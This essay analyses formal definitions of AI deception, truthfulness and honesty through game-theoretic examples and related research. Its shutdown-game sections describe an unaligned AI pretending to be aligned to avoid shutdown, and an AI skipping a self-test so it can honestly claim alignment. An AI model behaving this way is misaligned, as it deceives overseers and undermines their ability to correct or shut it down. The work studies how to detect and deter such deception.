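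The AI gives coordinates at every equilibrium. The human learns nothing from them, so any guess earns her 0.5 on average. To test for influence, we consider what would happen if the AI told her whether the diamond was there. She would always guess correctly, but the AI would earn 0 instead of 1, so telling her is not a best response. An informed human would guess correctly whatever the AI did, so the AI has a signalling incentive. It also has a deception incentive, because the human at the equilibrium is wrong half the time and an informed human never is.

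The diagram has no path from the human's guess to the AI's payoff, so the AI would receive a payoff of 1 even if she always guessed correctly. The AI misleads her only because the policy with the highest payoff happens to leave her uninformed.

The result also depends on how the model represents the human's limitations. It treats all precise predictions as the same move, whether the coordinates place the diamond inside or outside the vault. If the human could tell these predictions apart, the model would have to treat them as separate moves, and she could infer the diamond's location from them. The AI's policy would then be truthful, even though the AI's actions and reward would be the same.

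The example comes from *Eliciting latent knowledge*, a report by the Alignment Research Center (ARC). ARC describes the core difficulty as learning how to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. In ARC's version, the AI answers in plain language. ARC's *ELK prize results* contrasts two ways a system might answer the question "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" A "human simulator" gives the answer a human would believe from what she can observe, while a "direct translator" reports what the AI predicts has happened. If a thief takes the diamond but the camera images look normal, the human simulator still answers yes. Ward and colleagues' version is simpler because its AI says nothing false and only fails to inform.

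### Withholding a report that the sender has not read

The third game is the nuclear command system described earlier, in which an AI reveals or withholds a report that predicts an attack with probability p. The human earns 1 for the right decision and -1 for the wrong one. The AI's developers trained it to prevent launches, so it earns 1 if the human doesn't launch and -1 if she does, regardless of what the report predicts.

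If the AI reveals the report, the human launches with probability p, and the AI earns 1 - 2p on average. If the AI withholds it, the human decides knowing only p. Here are the payoffs when the human responds as well as she can.

| Chance of attack | AI's policy | Human's response | AI's payoff | Human's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.6 | Reveal | Launch only if the report predicts an attack | -0.2 | 1 |
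| p = 0.6 | Withhold | Always launch | -1 | 0.2 |
| p = 0.4 | Reveal | Launch only if the report predicts an attack | 0.2 | 1 |
| p = 0.4 | Withhold | Never launch | 1 | 0.2 |

The AI's policy switches at p = 0.5. At p = 0.6 the AI does better by revealing the report, because the report will stop the human from launching in 40% of cases. At p = 0.4 the AI withholds the report, because an uninformed human would not launch and the report could only cause launches.

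The AI has a signalling incentive in both situations. At p = 0.6, withholding the report is not a best response, and it would make the human launch in the 40% of cases where she now holds back. At p = 0.4, revealing the report is not a best response, and it would make her launch in the 40% of cases where the report predicts an attack. In the informed game, she reads the report herself, so the AI cannot influence her.

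The deception test distinguishes the two situations. At p = 0.6, the human acts exactly as an informed human would, so the AI is truthful and has no incentive to deceive her. At p = 0.4, she fails to launch whenever the report predicts an attack, so the AI has an incentive to deceive her about the report, even though the AI has never read it.

The game takes its name, revealing and denying, from one of the patterns that Pfeffer and Gal (2007), in *On the Reasoning Patterns of Agents in Games*, used to explain why an agent cares about its decision. They showed that, under certain assumptions about the agents' strategies, four patterns cover every such case. Antos and Pfeffer (2012), in *Identifying reasoning patterns in games*, describe them informally. In signalling, an agent communicates information that another agent would value, to get a favourable response. In revealing-denying, an agent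 allows or blocks the flow of information to another agent for the same purpose. In direct effect, an agent's choice affects its own payoff without going through anyone else's decision. In manipulation, an agent's choice affects another agent's payoff so as to change what that agent does.

Ward and colleagues' signalling incentive covers both information patterns. It also covers SmartVault, which fits neither pattern because the AI cares about its decision only because it directly affects the AI's own payoff. Pfeffer and Gal's patterns explain why an agent chooses as it does, whereas a signalling incentive can exist even if the receiver's response gives the sender no reason for its choice.

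### Which equilibrium to examine

Ward and colleagues (2022) state that the AI has an incentive to deceive at any Nash equilibrium of the nuclear game when p is below 0.5. This isn't quite right, because their claim covers every Nash equilibrium of the game and they overlook some.

Suppose p = 0.4 and the human plans to follow the report if she gets it and to launch if she doesn't. Withholding the report would now earn the AI -1, so it prefers to reveal it and earn 0.2. Since the AI always reveals the report, the human never has to carry out her threat, and making it doesn't lower her payoff. Both are therefore playing best responses, and the AI is truthful. A threat to launch with probability 0.4 would also be enough.

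A policy can also be untruthful when the AI has no deception incentive, as can happen at p = 0.6. Suppose the human would launch whatever the report said, even if it predicted no attack. The AI then earns -1 whether or not it reveals the report, so all its policies are best responses. If it always withholds the report, the human never has to act on the contents, and launching is the best she can do. She earns 0.2 instead of the 1 she would earn if informed, so the AI's policy is untruthful. But the AI has no deception incentive, because no other policy would earn it less.

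| Chance of attack | AI's policy | Human's plan for an event that never happens | Truthful? | Deception incentive? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p = 0.4 | Withhold | Follow the report if she gets it | No | Yes |
| p = 0.4 | Reveal | Launch if she gets no report | Yes | No |
| p = 0.6 | Reveal | Launch if she gets no report | Yes | No |
| p = 0.6 | Withhold | Launch whatever the report says | No | No |

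Neither of the overlooked equilibria is very plausible. At p = 0.4, a human who got no report would have no reason to launch. The AI hasn't read the report, so its refusal to deliver the report gives her no evidence about an attack, and she would earn -0.2 by launching and 0.2 by holding back. At p = 0.6, a human who got a report predicting no attack would earn 1 by holding back and -1 by launching.

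Game theorists use *equilibrium refinements* to rule out equilibria like these. The 2021 paper by Hammond and colleagues extends two of them to influence diagrams. Subgame perfection requires the agents' policies to form an equilibrium in every part of the game that can be solved on its own, which excludes threats that a rational agent would never carry out. Trembling-hand perfection requires each policy to remain a best response when the other agents make mistakes with a small probability. The second refinement is enough here. If the AI occasionally withholds the report by mistake at p = 0.4, the human must sometimes act without it, and she does better by holding back. The same is true at p = 0.6 if the AI occasionally reveals the report by mistake, because she must then sometimes act on a prediction of no attack. The implausible equilibrium disappears in both cases, and what remains agrees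 with the paper's analysis.

But a refinement doesn't always determine whether a game contains an incentive to deceive. At p = 0.5, a human without the report is indifferent between launching and holding back, so either plan is reasonable. The AI reveals the report if she is more likely to launch and withholds it if she is more likely to hold back. The first equilibrium is truthful, the second contains an incentive to deceive, and both are trembling-hand perfect. Ward and colleagues recognise that the answer varies in this case. They also say that games of incomplete information often have many equilibria and that they intend to add refinements. Until then, a claim that a game contains an incentive to deceive is incomplete unless it specifies the equilibrium.

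### Is it really an incentive to deceive?

One objection is that these tests find an "incentive to deceive" where most people would see no deception. The AI in SmartVault has no wish to mislead anybody and would do equally well if the human guessed correctly. The AI in the nuclear game doesn't know what is in the report, so it can't be hiding something it knows. Other definitions in game theory are narrower. In *A Game-Theoretic Foundation of Deception* (2018), whether a sender has an incentive to deceive depends on how the receiver's resulting action affects the sender's payoff. By that standard, the AI in SmartVault has nothing to gain from deceiving the human, because the human's guess doesn't affect its payoff.

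The name "deception incentive" suggests more than the definition supports. The influence test finds a policy the sender has reason to avoid and checks that the receiver would act differently if the sender played it. It doesn't check whether the sender avoids that policy *because of* the receiver's response. In SmartVault, the AI avoids plain statements because they bring it no reward. The tests detect an incentive to behave in a way that leaves the receiver misinformed or uninformed, whatever the reason.

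Ward and colleagues regard this breadth as both a strength and a weakness. They argue that it suits safety-critical uses, where a guarantee should cover every kind of deception. A person deciding whether to launch a missile is in the same position whether the AI concealed the report out of malice or as a side effect of its training, which is a good reason not to require intent. However, their argument fits the truthfulness test better than the deception test, because the deception test misses two kinds of case which the truthfulness test catches, those where the AI could commit sabotage but doesn't and those where the human would launch whatever the report said.

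They also propose two ways to narrow the definition. The first separates intentional deception from side effects by checking whether the sender influences the receiver as a means to its own payoff. The second bases deception on honesty, so a sender has to signal accurately only what it has observed. Sahbane and colleagues later used a definition of the first kind that also requires the receiver to hold a false belief that the sender does not share.

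If deception required intent, SmartVault would no longer count, because its AI would give coordinates even if the human's guess were already fixed. That requirement alone would not exclude the nuclear game, where the AI withholds the report to prevent a launch. Basing deception on honesty would exclude the nuclear game, because the AI hasn't read the report, but not SmartVault, where the AI knows where the diamond is and doesn't tell the human in terms she can understand. Of the three games, only the shutdown game would still count as deception under both changes. Ward and colleagues warn that honesty gives a weaker assurance than truthfulness, because a system could meet some definitions of honesty and still deceive by manipulating its own beliefs.

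## Choosing between truthfulness, honesty and other standards

Ward and his co-authors set a demanding standard for truthfulness. A sender can fail it without saying anything false, and even without knowing the fact in question. Whether it is worth requiring depends on what the receiver gains from it and how well easier standards would protect her.

### What truthfulness guarantees the receiver

Ward and colleagues prove two results about the receiver's payoff. The payoff shortcut relies on Lemma 1, which covers an informed game where the receiver sees the fact directly. If seeing the fact doesn't itself change her payoff, and the other agents keep the same policies, a receiver who responds optimally does at least as well in the informed game as in the original.

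Lemma 1 holds only while the other agents' policies stay fixed. Suppose a bookmaker can offer a bet on a coin that he has already tossed. A player who takes the bet wins 2 if she calls the coin correctly and loses 1 if she doesn't. The bookmaker pays her winnings, keeps her losses and gains 1 in publicity from running the bet. If she has to guess, they each earn 0.5 on average, so he offers the bet. If she can see the coin and he still offers the bet, her payoff rises to 2, as the lemma implies. But if he knows that she can see the coin, he expects to lose 1, so he withdraws the bet and she earns nothing. The lemma therefore doesn't imply that a receiver always gains from being informed when the sender knows that she is.

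Under Theorem 2, in a two-player game that meets a certain condition, no sender policy gives a best-responding receiver a higher payoff than a truthful one does. In the shutdown game, for example, the human gets a payoff of 1 when the AI plays honestly, and no other AI policy would give her more.

Ward and colleagues write the condition as Pr(U_T | D_S, D_T) = Pr(U_T | D_T), which means that once we know the receiver's decision, the sender's action gives no further information about the receiver's payoff. The shutdown game violates this condition if we take it literally. If the AI plays honestly and the human leaves every AI running, her decision never varies, but she earns 1 whenever the AI helps and -1 whenever it doesn't, so the AI's move predicts her payoff perfectly. The move doesn't cause the payoff, however, since the AI's type determines both. Ward and colleagues check their condition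 by looking for paths in the diagram from the AI's move to the human's payoff that avoid her decision, so they evidently mean a causal condition, that the sender's action can affect the receiver's payoff only through the receiver's decision.

The theorem fails without this causal condition. Suppose the human also gains 3 whenever the AI helps. Honest play then earns her 2.5 on average: 1 from her shutdown decisions and 1.5 from the help, because only half of all AIs help. She does better with an untruthful AI that always helps, which earns her 3 even though she has to guess its type.

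The condition is not enough, even when read causally. Suppose the receiver has to guess a second fact, W, and V does not affect her payoff. Every sender policy is then truthful about V, including one that always sends the same message, but the receiver would do better with a policy that reveals W. The problem also arises when V does affect her payoff, for example when V and W are each a fair coin toss and she earns 1 for guessing V correctly and 3 for guessing W correctly.

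| Sender's policy | Receiver's payoff | Payoff if she also saw V | Truthful about V? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reveal V only | 1 + 1.5 = 2.5 | 2.5 | Yes |
| Reveal W only | 0.5 + 3 = 3.5 | 4 | No |

The receiver gets 1 more under the untruthful policy than under the truthful one, although the sender's action affects her only through her guesses. Ward and colleagues' proof has a gap. It shows that a truthful policy earns the receiver as much as she would get by seeing V under *that same policy*, but then compares policies as though this informed payoff were the same under each. Here it is 2.5 under one policy and 4 under the other.

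The fix is the same as for the plant with two sensors. If V includes everything that the receiver's payoff depends on, apart from her own decision, her informed payoff is the same whatever the sender does. Truthful policies are then exactly the ones that give her this maximum payoff, and Theorem 2 holds.

### What the other standards require

Honesty depends on the sender's beliefs. In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) call an answer honest if it names the value that the agent considers most probable, given what it has observed. Their example is an AI that answers questions about the weather from a report of temperature, rainfall and wind speed. If somebody asks it whether the sun was shining, the honest answer is its best guess, because the report doesn't measure sunshine. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, which is a different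 test from Definition 7. The AI that says "yes" for no and "no" for yes passes Definition 7, but none of its answers is true.

Friedl and colleagues point out that an agent can always be honest but can't always be right. If the AI in the shutdown game makes the wrong move 10% of the time because it misjudges its own type, its policy is honest but untruthful. The two standards converge as the sender's knowledge improves. Friedl and colleagues prove that in suitable environments, if an agent is in a position to infer the answer and is capable enough, its honest policies are exactly those that always give correct answers.

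The difficulty with an honesty standard is finding out what an AI believes. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) notes that researchers can sometimes tell from a model's internal workings what it assesses to be true, and calls honesty "operationally undefined" where they can't. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) relies on behaviour instead. It compares what a model states with what it consistently holds about the same proposition, and treats factual accuracy separately.

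*Lying and Deception in Games* (Sobel, 2020) distinguishes lying, deception and damage. A message is a *lie* if its accepted meaning excludes the true state of the world, so we can identify a lie without knowing how anyone will react to it. A vague message can be true without being the whole truth. A ban on lies would still permit much misleading communication. *From Hallucination to Scheming* (2026) sorts the ways language models mislead into fabrication, omission and "pragmatic distortion" (true statements that mislead through framing, emphasis or implication), and only fabrication involves saying something false.

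*Deception*, for Sobel, depends on what the receiver believes after each message the sender could have sent. Write b_m for the receiver's beliefs after the message m, and b_n for her beliefs after some alternative n that gives the true state at least some chance. Then m is deceptive if

b_m = p × b_n + (1 − p) × r

where p is less than 1 and r is a set of beliefs that gives the true state no chance at all. In other words, sending m instead of n dilutes the receiver's beliefs with something false. The comparison is with what the sender could have said, so a receiver who ignores every message can't be deceived. Definition 7 has no such exemption. If a sender always sends the same message and the receiver ignores all messages, the sender's policy is still untruthful whenever she would do better by knowing the fact.

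A message causes *damage* if another message would have led the receiver to a decision that is better for her in the actual state. To identify damage, we need to know her payoffs as well as her beliefs.

In other accounts, deception depends on intention. Sahbane and colleagues start from the philosophical idea that deceiving means intentionally causing a false belief that the deceiver doesn't hold. Formally, a sender deceives a receiver about a statement if the sender intentionally causes the receiver's decision, the receiver falsely believes the statement, and the sender does not believe it. They define belief and intention by behaviour. A sender intends an outcome if it would have been content with another policy, such as the honest one, had the outcome been guaranteed anyway.

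| Standard | Applies to | What we must know to apply it |
|---|---|---|
| Truthfulness (Definition 7) | A policy | The facts, the payoffs of the receiver and any other responding agents, and all their best responses |
| Honesty | An answer or a policy | What the answer means and what the sender believes |
| Lying | A message | What the message means and what the sender takes to be true |
| Deception (Sobel) | A message in a given state | What the receiver would believe after each possible message |
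| Damage | A message in a given state | What the receiver would do after each possible message, and her payoffs |
| Intentional deception | A policy in a given state | How both agents would act if they saw the fact, and how the sender would act if the outcome were guaranteed |

### The war game under each standard

The war game is useful for comparing these standards because its sender, the defender, rarely misleads. The defender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It earns 2 if it is not attacked, and another 1 if it acts as its type prefers, defending when strong and retreating when weak. The attacker sees only whether the defender defends or retreats. It earns 1 for attacking a weak defender or leaving a strong one alone, and 0 otherwise. Suppose the attacker attacks only when the defender retreats, which is a best response to both of the policies below.

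| | Strong (90%) | Weak (10%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, honest play | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Defender, always defending | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Attacker, against honest play | 1 | 1 | 1.0 |
| Attacker, against always defending | 1 | 0 | 0.9 |

Always defending is a best response that gains the defender 0.1 at the attacker's expense, but unlike honest play, it is not truthful. The defender also has a deception incentive at this equilibrium, because honest play is not a best response and would change the attacker's decision when the defender is weak, and because the defender could not influence an attacker who saw its strength.

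The defender doesn't lie, because neither defending nor retreating has an accepted meaning. Sobel concludes the same about a model of military feints, in which one side commits resources to mislead the other about where it will fight. Friedl and colleagues' definition of honesty doesn't apply either, because nobody has asked the defender a question. If we agreed to read defending as the claim "I am strong", a weak defender who defended would be both lying and dishonest, but this verdict would depend on our agreement.

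Sobel's definition of deception needs no such agreement. After seeing the defender defend, the attacker believes that it is strong with probability 0.9. Suppose that a retreat would convince the attacker that the defender was weak. Defending is then deceptive when the defender is weak, because it leaves the attacker assigning probability 0.1 to the truth when a retreat would have made it certain (p is 0.1, and r is certainty that the defender is strong). It is also damaging, because the attacker earns 0 and would have earned 1 after a retreat. A strong defender that defends does nothing wrong by either standard. Sobel's definitions apply to actions in particular states, whereas truthfulness is a property of the whole policy.

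This is also deception under the intentional definition. If the attacker were certain not to attack, the defender would switch to honest play, which would earn it 3 in every case, while always defending would earn only 2.9. The defender therefore intends to prevent the attack. A weak defender also leaves the attacker with the false belief described earlier. The last condition, that the defender does not itself believe it is strong, holds because the defender acts the same way whatever it sees. Under the behavioural definition, it therefore counts as having no belief about its strength, even though it has observed its strength directly.

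Some economists would deny that the attacker is deceived, because it knows that weak defenders also stand their ground and it is right about the odds. Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani (2007), whose view Sobel discusses, count a belief as false only if it conflicts with the prior odds and the agents' equilibrium policies, so nobody can have a false belief at an equilibrium. Sobel disagrees, because a better-informed sender can leave a rational receiver with inaccurate beliefs in particular cases. His view is more useful to somebody who has to rely on the signal, such as the attacker, which knows that it will be wrong in a tenth of cases but can't tell which ones.

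### Receivers who take signals at face value

Lemma 1, Theorem 2 and Definition 7 all assume that the receiver responds as well as possible to the sender's actual policy. The inverted policy in the shutdown game shows why this assumption matters. A human who knows the rule earns 1, but a trusting human who takes help as a sign of alignment earns -1. The trusting human would earn 0 from an AI that always helps, so that untruthful policy is better for her than the truthful inverted one.

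If a fraction t of humans are trusting and the rest know the rule, the inverted policy gives humans an average payoff of 1 − 2t. When more than half are trusting, this average is lower than it would be with an AI that always helps. Honest play gives both groups a payoff of 1, because the literal reading of the signal is also the correct one.

Sobel calls a receiver *credulous* if she takes each message in its accepted meaning and updates her beliefs to match. A lie then leaves her certain of something false, while a vague truth leaves her uncertain. A less credulous receiver may not be misled. If every letter of recommendation exaggerates by the same amount and every employer allows for it, the letters contain lies but deceive nobody. The same letters would deceive employers who are new to the custom, so whether a message is deceptive can depend on who receives it.

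Research on language models often assumes a credulous receiver. *When Do Large Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) counts output as deceptive if it communicates the opposite of a truth available to the model and would serve the model's instructions if a "credulous, rational recipient" acted on it. In *Evaluating & Reducing Deceptive Dialogue From Language Models with Multi-turn RL*, Abdulhai, Cheng and colleagues (2025) model a naive listener who assumes that whatever the speaker states is very probably true. Their measure, *belief misalignment*, is how much the distance between the listener's beliefs and the facts changes over a conversation, divided by the number of turns the speaker takes.

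They also tested which measures agree with human judgement. Twenty people rated how deceptive 60 dialogues were, 15 from each of four tasks, such as persuading a buyer to view a house. Belief misalignment correlated at 0.788 with their ratings, compared with 0.609 for a count of false statements. The sample is small, but the result suggests that people judge how deceptive a dialogue is more by its effect on the listener than by the number of falsehoods. People seem to use a different standard for the word "lie". Coleman and Kay (1981), whose experiment Sobel describes, asked people to classify eight stories. Whether the speaker believed the statement to be false mattered more than whether it was false or whether the speaker meant to deceive.

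Belief misalignment compares the listener's final beliefs with her initial beliefs, so it misses omissions that leave her beliefs unchanged. A seller who never mentions a leaking roof scores zero for that omission if the buyer's beliefs about the roof stay the same. Sobel considered and rejected prior beliefs as a baseline. A sender who reveals half of what they know may improve on the receiver's prior beliefs but still leaves her worse informed than they could have. That sender falls short by Sobel's definition, and also by Definition 7 if the missing half would improve her decision.

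### Honest senders who mislead

The shutdown game can illustrate Ward and colleagues' warning that a system might deceive by manipulating its own beliefs. Suppose that 60% of AIs are aligned and that an AI can learn its type only by running a self-test. An AI that skips the test believes that it is probably aligned, so if the human asks, its honest answer is "aligned", whatever its type. Every AI gives her this answer, so she leaves them all running and earns 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If every AI ran the test and reported the result, she would earn 1. An AI that wants to stay on has good reason to skip the test, because it then always stays on, instead of 60% of the time. It is honest because it never says anything that it doesn't believe, but its policy is untruthful.

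This example also shows a weakness in defining an honest answer as the most probable value. An AI that is 60% sure gives the same answer as one that is 99% sure, so the human can't tell them apart. Having the AI state probabilities helps, but makes its honesty harder to check. Sobel gives the example of a weather forecaster whose information puts the chance of rain at 95% but who announces 5%. Sobel would like to call this a lie, but admits that an observer may not be able to establish what information the forecaster had.

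Ignorance also protects the AI in the nuclear command system, which breaches truthfulness but not honesty when it withholds a report it hasn't read.

Honesty is also hard to train for. Developers can't reward it directly if they can't observe an AI's beliefs, so the natural substitute is to reward correct answers. Friedl and colleagues describe an AI that learns to judge whether computer code is correct, using labels from a human engineer. Even if every label is right, the AI may learn to predict what the engineer would say instead of whether the code works. Both policies get full reward in training. They differ only on code with faults too subtle for the engineer to find, which is where people most need the AI's own judgement. The paper's main theorem generalises this example. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, a training method that doesn't favour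 some equally capable agents over others can't guarantee an honest one. If the evaluator makes mistakes in training that an AI could learn to predict, every agent capable enough to maximise its reward will be dishonest.

### When the truth leads to a worse decision

The online essay *Formalizing Deception* uses a standard that may seem simpler, which sets aside meanings, beliefs and intentions and considers only whether the receiver decides well. In its example, Alice, a police officer, must convict Bob or let him go, and earns 1 if she is right and -1 if she is wrong. Judy shares Alice's goal and knows whether Bob is guilty. A set of Alice's observations counts as deceptive if Judy would prefer Alice to decide without it.

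By this definition, an innocent man who truthfully admits that he was the last person seen with the victim may be deceiving Alice, because the admission may get him convicted. If he invents a better alibi and she believes it, he is not deceiving her. The essay acknowledges both results and defends the definition by arguing that Alice cares more about deciding correctly than about having an accurate picture of events.

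For example, suppose that 30% of suspects are guilty, and that 80% of guilty suspects and 20% of innocent ones were the last person seen with the victim. If suspects say nothing about this, Alice lets them all go and earns 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4 on average. Suppose instead that every suspect tells her the truth about it.

| Suspect | Share of all cases | Alice's decision | Contribution to her average |
|---|---|---|---|
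| Guilty, last seen with victim | 24% | Convict | +0.24 |
| Innocent, last seen with victim | 14% | Convict | -0.14 |
| Guilty, not last seen with victim | 6% | Let go | -0.06 |
| Innocent, not last seen with victim | 56% | Let go | +0.56 |

Her average rises to 0.6, even though the truth leads her to convict an innocent man in 14% of cases. Lemma 1 shows that information can't lower the average for somebody who uses it well, but the lemma doesn't cover individual cases. A standard based on the result of each observation will therefore rule out some true and useful evidence. Definition 7 avoids this because it applies to the policy as a whole.

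Sobel's standards apply case by case, and an analyst must settle what counts as the state of the world before using them to call a true statement deceptive. Suppose an innocent Bob admits that he was the last person seen with the victim, and that his silence would have left Alice's beliefs unchanged. The admission is damaging however the state is defined. If the state consists only of Bob's guilt or innocence, the admission is also deceptive, because it moves Alice away from the truth. If the state also includes whether he was the last person seen with the victim, the admission is not deceptive, but silence would be, because it would leave open possibilities that he could have ruled out.

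A deceptive message can also help the receiver. Suppose a patient has infection A but doesn't know whether she has A, B or C. Her payoff from treatment is 1 if she has A or C and −2 if she has B, and her payoff from refusing it is 0. One leaflet would lead her to believe that A and B each had a 50% chance, so she would refuse. Another would lead her to believe that A and B each had a 25% chance and C a 50% chance, so she would accept and recover. The second leaflet is deceptive by Sobel's definition because it mixes the beliefs the first would have given her with a false belief in C, but the first leaflet is the damaging one.

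Sobel shows that a deceptive message must be damaging if the alternative message would have moved the receiver's beliefs straight towards certainty about the truth and changed her best decision. With only two possible states, every deceptive message meets the condition about beliefs, which is why the war game did not reveal a difference between deception and damage.

### Which standard suits which purpose

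Truthfulness suits systems whose output determines a high-stakes decision, where the person deciding needs the facts whatever the sender's motives. The fact V should cover everything the decision depends on, so that Theorem 2 holds. It also makes sense to require that a person who takes the messages at face value does as well as an informed one. In the shutdown game, this requirement rules out the inverted policy and leaves only honest play.

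Truthfulness is too strict a standard for a general-purpose assistant. The assistant would fail whenever it didn't know something its user needed or kept somebody's medical records private. The rules in *Confidently Deceptive* (2026) for judging language models' answers are closer to what people expect of an assistant. They exclude ordinary mistakes and cases where the model protects private information or openly declines to disclose something. Honesty fits this use better than truthfulness, but the self-test example suggests that the assistant should also indicate how sure it is and should not avoid evidence in order to keep a convenient belief.

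Regulators have reason to focus on damage. The US Federal Trade Commission's policy, as Sobel describes it, treats a practice as deceptive if it misleads a consumer who acts reasonably and materially affects her. His definition of damage covers all three elements. A rule against lying would be simpler to apply because it doesn't require a model of how consumers respond, but it would permit misleading statements that are literally true. Sobel also notes that a legal ban on lying may need an objective test of truth instead of one based on the speaker's beliefs.

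Intention matters most to somebody who wants to know why a system misled people and how to stop it. The survey *AI Deception* defines deception by its effects, so that researchers can detect it without assuming that a model has mental states, but it still treats intention as essential where a model's reasoning suggests strategic manipulation. The SmartVault AI misleads only as a side effect, so its developers could fix the problem by rewarding plain statements more. The defender in the war game misleads to prevent an attack. A weak defender gets 2 by defending and 1 by retreating, so it would need a bonus of more than 1 to prefer retreating.

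## When truth-telling can be an equilibrium, and how to make it one

The AI in the shutdown game deceives because it cares ten times as much about staying on as about whether it helps, a figure Ward and colleagues chose for their example. To find how much the AI could care about staying on and still be honest, we can replace the 10 with a weight k ≥ 0, so its payoff is V × D_S + k × D_T.

### How much the AI can care about staying on

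Only honest and inverted play are truthful in this game, so a truthful equilibrium has to use one of them.

If the AI plays honestly, the human copies its move. An unaligned AI then earns 1 - k by refusing to help and k - 1 by pretending to be aligned, so pretending raises its payoff by 2(k - 1). An aligned AI earns 1 + k by helping and -1 - k by refusing, so it never gains by switching. Honest play is therefore an equilibrium policy if and only if k is at most 1.

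If the AI plays the inverted policy, the human does the opposite of what the AI does. Under this policy, an unaligned AI helps and is shut down, which earns it -1 - k. It would earn 1 + k by refusing, so it always switches to refusing. The inverted policy is therefore never an equilibrium, and a truthful equilibrium exists only if k is at most 1.

When k is below 1, honest play is also the only equilibrium policy, because an AI loses 2 by acting against its taste and can gain at most 2k from the human's response. At k = 1 the two amounts are equal, and always helping is an equilibrium policy as well. At k = 10, an unaligned AI gains a net 18 by pretending, so making it honest requires removing that gain.

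### What it costs to remove the gain

Suppose the human learns the AI's type from another source with probability a, and otherwise copies the AI's move. An unaligned AI that pretends now stays on only if the human doesn't learn its type. It earns -1 + k(1 - 2a) on average, compared with 1 - k for refusing. Its gain from pretending is therefore 2(k(1 - a) - 1), which is the earlier formula with k replaced by k(1 - a). Honesty is an equilibrium policy if a is at least 1 - 1/k, which is 0.9 when k = 10.

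So the human has to find the answer herself in nine cases out of ten for the AI to tell her the truth in the tenth. If she checked slightly less often and the AI always helped, she would still earn almost 0.9 from her own checks, and honesty raises this to 1.

She can save some effort by checking only the AIs that help, since a refusal already tells her that an AI is unaligned. Under honest play half of all AIs help, so she would check 45% of all cases. But the remedy has other requirements:

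- The check has to be accurate. If it misses one pretender in ten, she has to check every AI that helps to catch the necessary 90%.
- The AI must not be able to tell whether she will check it. Otherwise it would pretend whenever she wasn't going to.
- She has to keep checking even though, if the remedy works, she never catches anybody.

The last requirement matters whenever checking costs anything. If every AI were honest, the human would save money by not checking, and then unaligned AIs would pretend again. Suppose a check costs her 0.1 and she can't commit to checking in advance. In one equilibrium, she checks 90% of the AIs that help, and one unaligned AI in 19 pretends, which is just enough to make a check worth its cost. She earns about 0.95, close to the maximum, but the AI's policy is not truthful.

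Suppose instead that an unaligned AI that helps receives a penalty F with probability q. Honesty then requires qF to be at least 18, so F must be at least 36 if q = 0.5, and at least 180 if q = 0.1, which is nine times what the AI loses by being shut down. This assumes that someone can later establish that the AI pretended, and that the AI expects the penalty and weighs it on the same scale as its other payoffs. If shutdown is the worst available penalty, F can't exceed 20, and q must again be at least 0.9.

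The human can combine the two remedies. If she checks half of the AIs that help, the gain from pretending falls from 18 to 8. A penalty of 16 for the pretenders she catches, on top of shutting them down, would then be enough to cancel the remaining gain.

A third remedy, which requires no evidence about the AI's type, is to make every AI that helps pay a charge T. An unaligned AI would pay at most 18 to pass as aligned, while an aligned AI would pay up to 22 because it gains from helping as well as from staying on. Any charge between 18 and 22 therefore separates the two types, as degrees separate workers in Spence's model. However, only the aligned AIs end up paying, and a charge of 20 lowers an aligned AI's payoff from 11 to -9.

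| Remedy at k = 10 | Condition for honest play | Other equilibria |
|---|---|---|
| Human learns the type in a share a of cases | a is at least 0.9 | None if a is above 0.9 |
| Unaligned AIs that help pay F with probability q | qF is at least 18 | One in which no AI helps, which the intuitive criterion excludes |
| All AIs that help pay T | T is between 18 and 22 | One in which no AI helps, which the intuitive criterion doesn't exclude |

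Checks eliminate the equilibrium in which no AI helps, because they make the human's influence over the AI's payoff smaller than the AI's taste for helping or refusing. The other two remedies do not change that influence.

### When messages cost nothing

Honesty is possible in the shutdown game for small k because an unaligned AI gives something up by helping. Often, though, the sender's message is what economists call *cheap talk*, meaning that sending it doesn't directly affect the sender's payoff and the receiver can't verify it.

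Suppose the AI in the shutdown game can only say whether it is aligned, and cares only about staying on. It would then send whichever message was more likely to keep it running. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Cheap Talk* (2024) states that if a sender's preferences don't depend on the fact, then at every equilibrium the sender is indifferent among all the messages it sends. The human would therefore have to leave the AI running equally often after each message. With even odds on the AI's type, she could do this only if the messages were uninformative. The lecture also states that if the two sides' payoffs always sum to zero, cheap talk never improves on a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the messages are uninformative.

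Sobel and Crawford (1982), in *Strategic Information Transmission*, analysed the cases in between, where the sender's and the receiver's interests partly agree. They showed that, under standard assumptions, the sender divides the range of possible facts into intervals and in effect reports only which interval the fact lies in. (Kono and Kandori (2021) later found incorrect statements in the proof that such equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one. The theorem itself stands.)

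A slide set from Duke University (2025) illustrates the model with a manager and shareholders. The manager knows a figure m, which is equally likely to lie anywhere between 0 and 1. The shareholders want investment y to match m, so their payoff is -(y - m)². The manager wants a larger company, so his payoff is -(y - (m + b))², where the *bias* b measures the conflict of interest.

With a bias of 0.1, the manager can't be believed if he reports exact figures. If the shareholders took his figure at face value, he would add 0.1 to it. But he can credibly say whether m is above or below 0.3:

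1. If he says "below", the shareholders do best by investing 0.15, the middle of the interval from 0 to 0.3. If he says "above", they invest 0.65.
2. When m is exactly 0.3, the manager wants 0.4. Both investments are 0.25 away from this, so he is indifferent.
3. When m is lower, he prefers 0.15, and when it is higher, he prefers 0.65. He therefore has no reason to send the wrong message.

The same reasoning determines how many messages are possible. At a boundary between two intervals, the manager wants an investment b above the boundary, so he is indifferent between the two messages only if the upper interval is 4b longer than the lower one. With N messages, the length L of the first interval must therefore be positive and satisfy NL + 2bN(N - 1) = 1. When b is 0.1, two messages give L = 0.3, and three are impossible because the second term alone is 1.2. When b is 0.25 or more, even two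 messages are impossible, and the manager can convey nothing. When b is 0.01, at most seven messages are possible.

| Manager's policy, with b = 0.1 | Shareholders' average loss | Manager's average loss | Equilibrium? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always send the same message | 0.083 | 0.093 | Yes |
| Say whether m is above 0.3 | 0.031 | 0.041 | Yes |
| Report m exactly | 0 | 0.010 | No |

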